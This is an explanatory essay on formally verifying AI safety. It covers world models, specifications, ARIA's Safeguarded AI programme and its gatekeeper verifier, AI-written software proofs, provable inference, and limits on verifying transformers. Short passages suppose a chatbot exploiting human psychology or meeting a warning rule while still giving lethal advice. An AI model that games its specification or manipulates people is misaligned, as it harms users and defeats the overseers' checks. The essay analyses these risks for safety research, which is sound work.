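Andrew Dickson raises this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For the Perseverance mission to Mars, engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes and answers Dickson's objection.

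The co-author replies that a world model must be correct but need not be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The ranges in the grid example work the same way, but wider, more cautious ranges are harder to satisfy. If the model allowed for demand of up to 1,200 megawatts, the gap between demand and wind would range from 600 to 1,100. The battery can cover a spread of only 400, so no setting of the gas plant would pass, and the operator would need a bigger battery.

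A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With hourly steps and ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. Guaranteeing 90% for a year would require someone to show that the chance of an error is at most about 12 in a million per hour.

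Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best, and critics doubt that these would be useful. The co-author suggests running the advanced controller alongside a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that, after the next step or two, the backup could still bring the system to safety. This could work for a grid, which has conventional controls to fall back on. It is less clear what backup could help once somebody has read bad advice.

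Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI that could threaten humanity would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. But it follows only that the AI could have such a model. They acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour may not be interpretable, and a proof is hard to trust if nobody can check the model it relies on. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

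For human behaviour, the proposal is to allow for a set of possible actions and require safety for all of them. This is manageable in the grid example because the wiring limits how much power customers can draw. There is no obvious limit on how people might respond to a persuasive chatbot. If a reader might do anything after any message, then any message might lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject them all. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The question is serious because the co-author recommends the proposal for systems that may be capable of such exploitation.

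Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and adds that monitoring the running system would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The commenter is mistaken about monitoring, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate. A monitor can raise an alarm when the model no longer holds, for example when demand passes 1,100 megawatts.

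Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. The paper's definition is broader and includes limits on the probability of failure, but its weakest option is an estimate that becomes correct only with unlimited computation. DLV's random sampling for traffic signs had the same weakness.

### No formula for harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

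A simpler measure may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. For example, a chatbot that must attach a warning to all medical advice could recommend a lethal dose with a warning attached. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because in most cases even unlimited data do not single out one set of preferences, and the learned specification is usually another network that nobody can interpret.

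The paper's examples vary in how hard they are to specify. For translating a program from C to Rust, engineers can write a specification that both versions do the same thing and that the Rust version lacks certain kinds of security flaw. For household robots, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying whole systems when their parts are too hard to specify, and starting with simpler tasks, such as ensuring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also expect AI to help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. They add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. The difficulty of writing specifications is therefore not a reason to prefer those approaches, but it still limits where anyone can use this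 one.

### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its outputs.

ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so many of the skills the team was meant to develop would probably appear in general models anyway. Dalrymple already thought it likely that no applicant would be selected when a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately.

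Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. Its new plan appeared in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for machine learning will go to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

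The work will begin with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, offers a precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

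The programme originally planned to use proof to restrain a powerful AI. It now plans to use AI to produce proofs that protect other systems, including from attackers who use AI. A verified firewall is useful whether or not AI companies accept a gatekeeper, but it guarantees nothing about what an AI does elsewhere.

The power grid is still among the intended applications. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to find a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a grid keeps it stable, because the system has too many possible states. She proposes using neural certificates instead, as Oxford's Fossil does. Training finds a candidate certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. Her reading list includes an early paper from Abate's group. The new tools would store each certificate with the world model it depends on and keep the counterexamples from failed attempts to guide the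 next search. This is still a goal. Fossil's published problems with a controller had at most three state variables, and a national grid has far more.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to put their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds work to help people write and audit them.

### Proofs of ordinary software, written by AI

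AI was soon writing proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Verifying seL4, by comparison, took 20 person-years of human work. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the same result.

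The specifications came from existing tests. Programmers check libraries like these by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned each test into a claim that the program finishes on every input without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proofs, which run to about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, so nobody has to read them.

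The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. The Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина) describes an image-decoder bug that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and then proved the repaired versions correct.

These are full proofs, but they apply only to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux. They also leave most of a library's intended behaviour unproven. For example, an image decoder that turned every file into a black square would satisfy the specification because it would never crash.

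Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment showing how much a more specific rule can help. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should obey. One method was to attempt an informal proof that the code was correct.

| Method | Bugs found when Claude had to work out the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied the rule |
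|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Open-ended code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

Some of the improvement may have come from the hint about where to look, since the code was known to break each rule. Claude may also have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, but that would not explain the difference between the columns, because the same model produced both.

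Anthropic could apply one specification, that a program never crashes, to 123 libraries because almost every program should meet it. The equivalent for a language model would be that it replies to every prompt, which is almost useless as a safety property. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that even for ordinary applications someone must write the specification before AI can write the proof. A model could draft a definition of harmful advice, and Rocq could check a proof that a system meets it, but Rocq can't check whether the definition matches what people mean by harm.

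### What can be proved about a language model

It is already possible to prove which very large language model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that does this, which its developers tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint, and then supplies a proof with each reply that those weights produced it. For 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. The system needs roughly 72 times as much graphics-card time as running the model normally.

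FlashProve can handle such a large model because each proof covers a single run, and every step of that run is ordinary arithmetic once the prompt is fixed. Proving robustness is a different and much harder problem, because the verifier has to cover every input in a region. FlashProve would certify a dangerous reply just as it would a helpful one. Its developers used Lean to prove the protocol sound, but they do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

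Proofs that cover whole regions of inputs exist only for much smaller models of a related kind. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, while Maverick has more than five million times as many. Even the winning tool left many of the vision transformer cases undecided.

Transformers are difficult to verify partly because of their size and partly because they use an operation called attention, which gives each word in a text a share of influence. The shares are calculated from exponentials of scores and always add up to 1. If there are two words and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each word's share lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both words contribute the value 10, the output is always 10. But interval arithmetic bounds each share separately, which allows both to be 0.88 at once, so its upper limit is 17.6.

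The two-ReLU network lost precision for the same reason, but a single split fixed the problem because a ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. Splitting is less effective here. An exponential remains curved however finely a verifier divides it, so the bounds improve without becoming exact. Computing the scores adds more error because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. The work also grows quickly with length, because a text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs to compare.

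Theoretical results suggest that a fast general method is unlikely. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025) that no algorithm can decide, for every idealised transformer of a common type, whether some input makes it give a chosen answer. The question becomes decidable when the transformer uses numbers of limited precision, as on a real computer, but some versions have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. Limiting the length of the text makes the number of inputs finite, but still too large to check each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

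Choosing a useful property to prove is also harder for text than for pictures. A picture with one slightly altered pixel is still a picture, but slightly altering the numbers that represent a word usually produces numbers that match no word. Replacing whole words avoids this problem, but some replacements should change the model's answer, such as changing "take" to "avoid" in a doctor's instructions.

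In their February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa examined 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. They found that scaling to large and complex models remained a problem and listed language models among the subjects for future research.

### York's route

John McDermid, who directed York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gave evidence on language models to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023). Other witnesses had argued for open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. McDermid replied that he would learn nothing from looking at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". He wanted to know, for example, whether the training data matched the setting in which people would use the model.

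Weights are more useful to a verifier than to a person, but verification also requires a property to check, and that property depends on the setting. In McDermid's example, a model that recommends treatment for adults with sepsis may give bad advice on a children's ward, although its weights are the same.

McDermid called testing before release necessary but "far from sufficient", because the range of possible behaviour is too large. He thought safety cases could carry over to AI, along with other practices from aviation and similar industries, such as having different systems do the same job and comparing their answers, or designing systems so that engineers can diagnose them. When the UK's air traffic control system failed in 2014, its designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had built the software to be analysable. If they had only restarted it, it would have failed again. McDermid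 said that nobody yet knew how to design language models that could be diagnosed like this.

In 2025 McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and other York researchers proposed the BIG argument, a safety case for AI of all kinds that is meant to be *balanced*, *integrated* and *grounded*. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical argument with the social and ethical ones. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. AMLAS supplies the part of the argument about narrow learned components. For general-purpose models, the York team also wants engineers to examine hazards from the models' advanced capabilities and the open settings in which people use them.

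Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Under the BIG argument, engineers would start with the hospital rather than the model, asking what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy, how often that occurs, and whether a doctor would notice. A tool like FlashProve could show that the supplier is still running the model that was tested. For a public chatbot, nobody can list every use or user, so the engineers would have to argue that they had found the hazards that matter, which no proof could establish.
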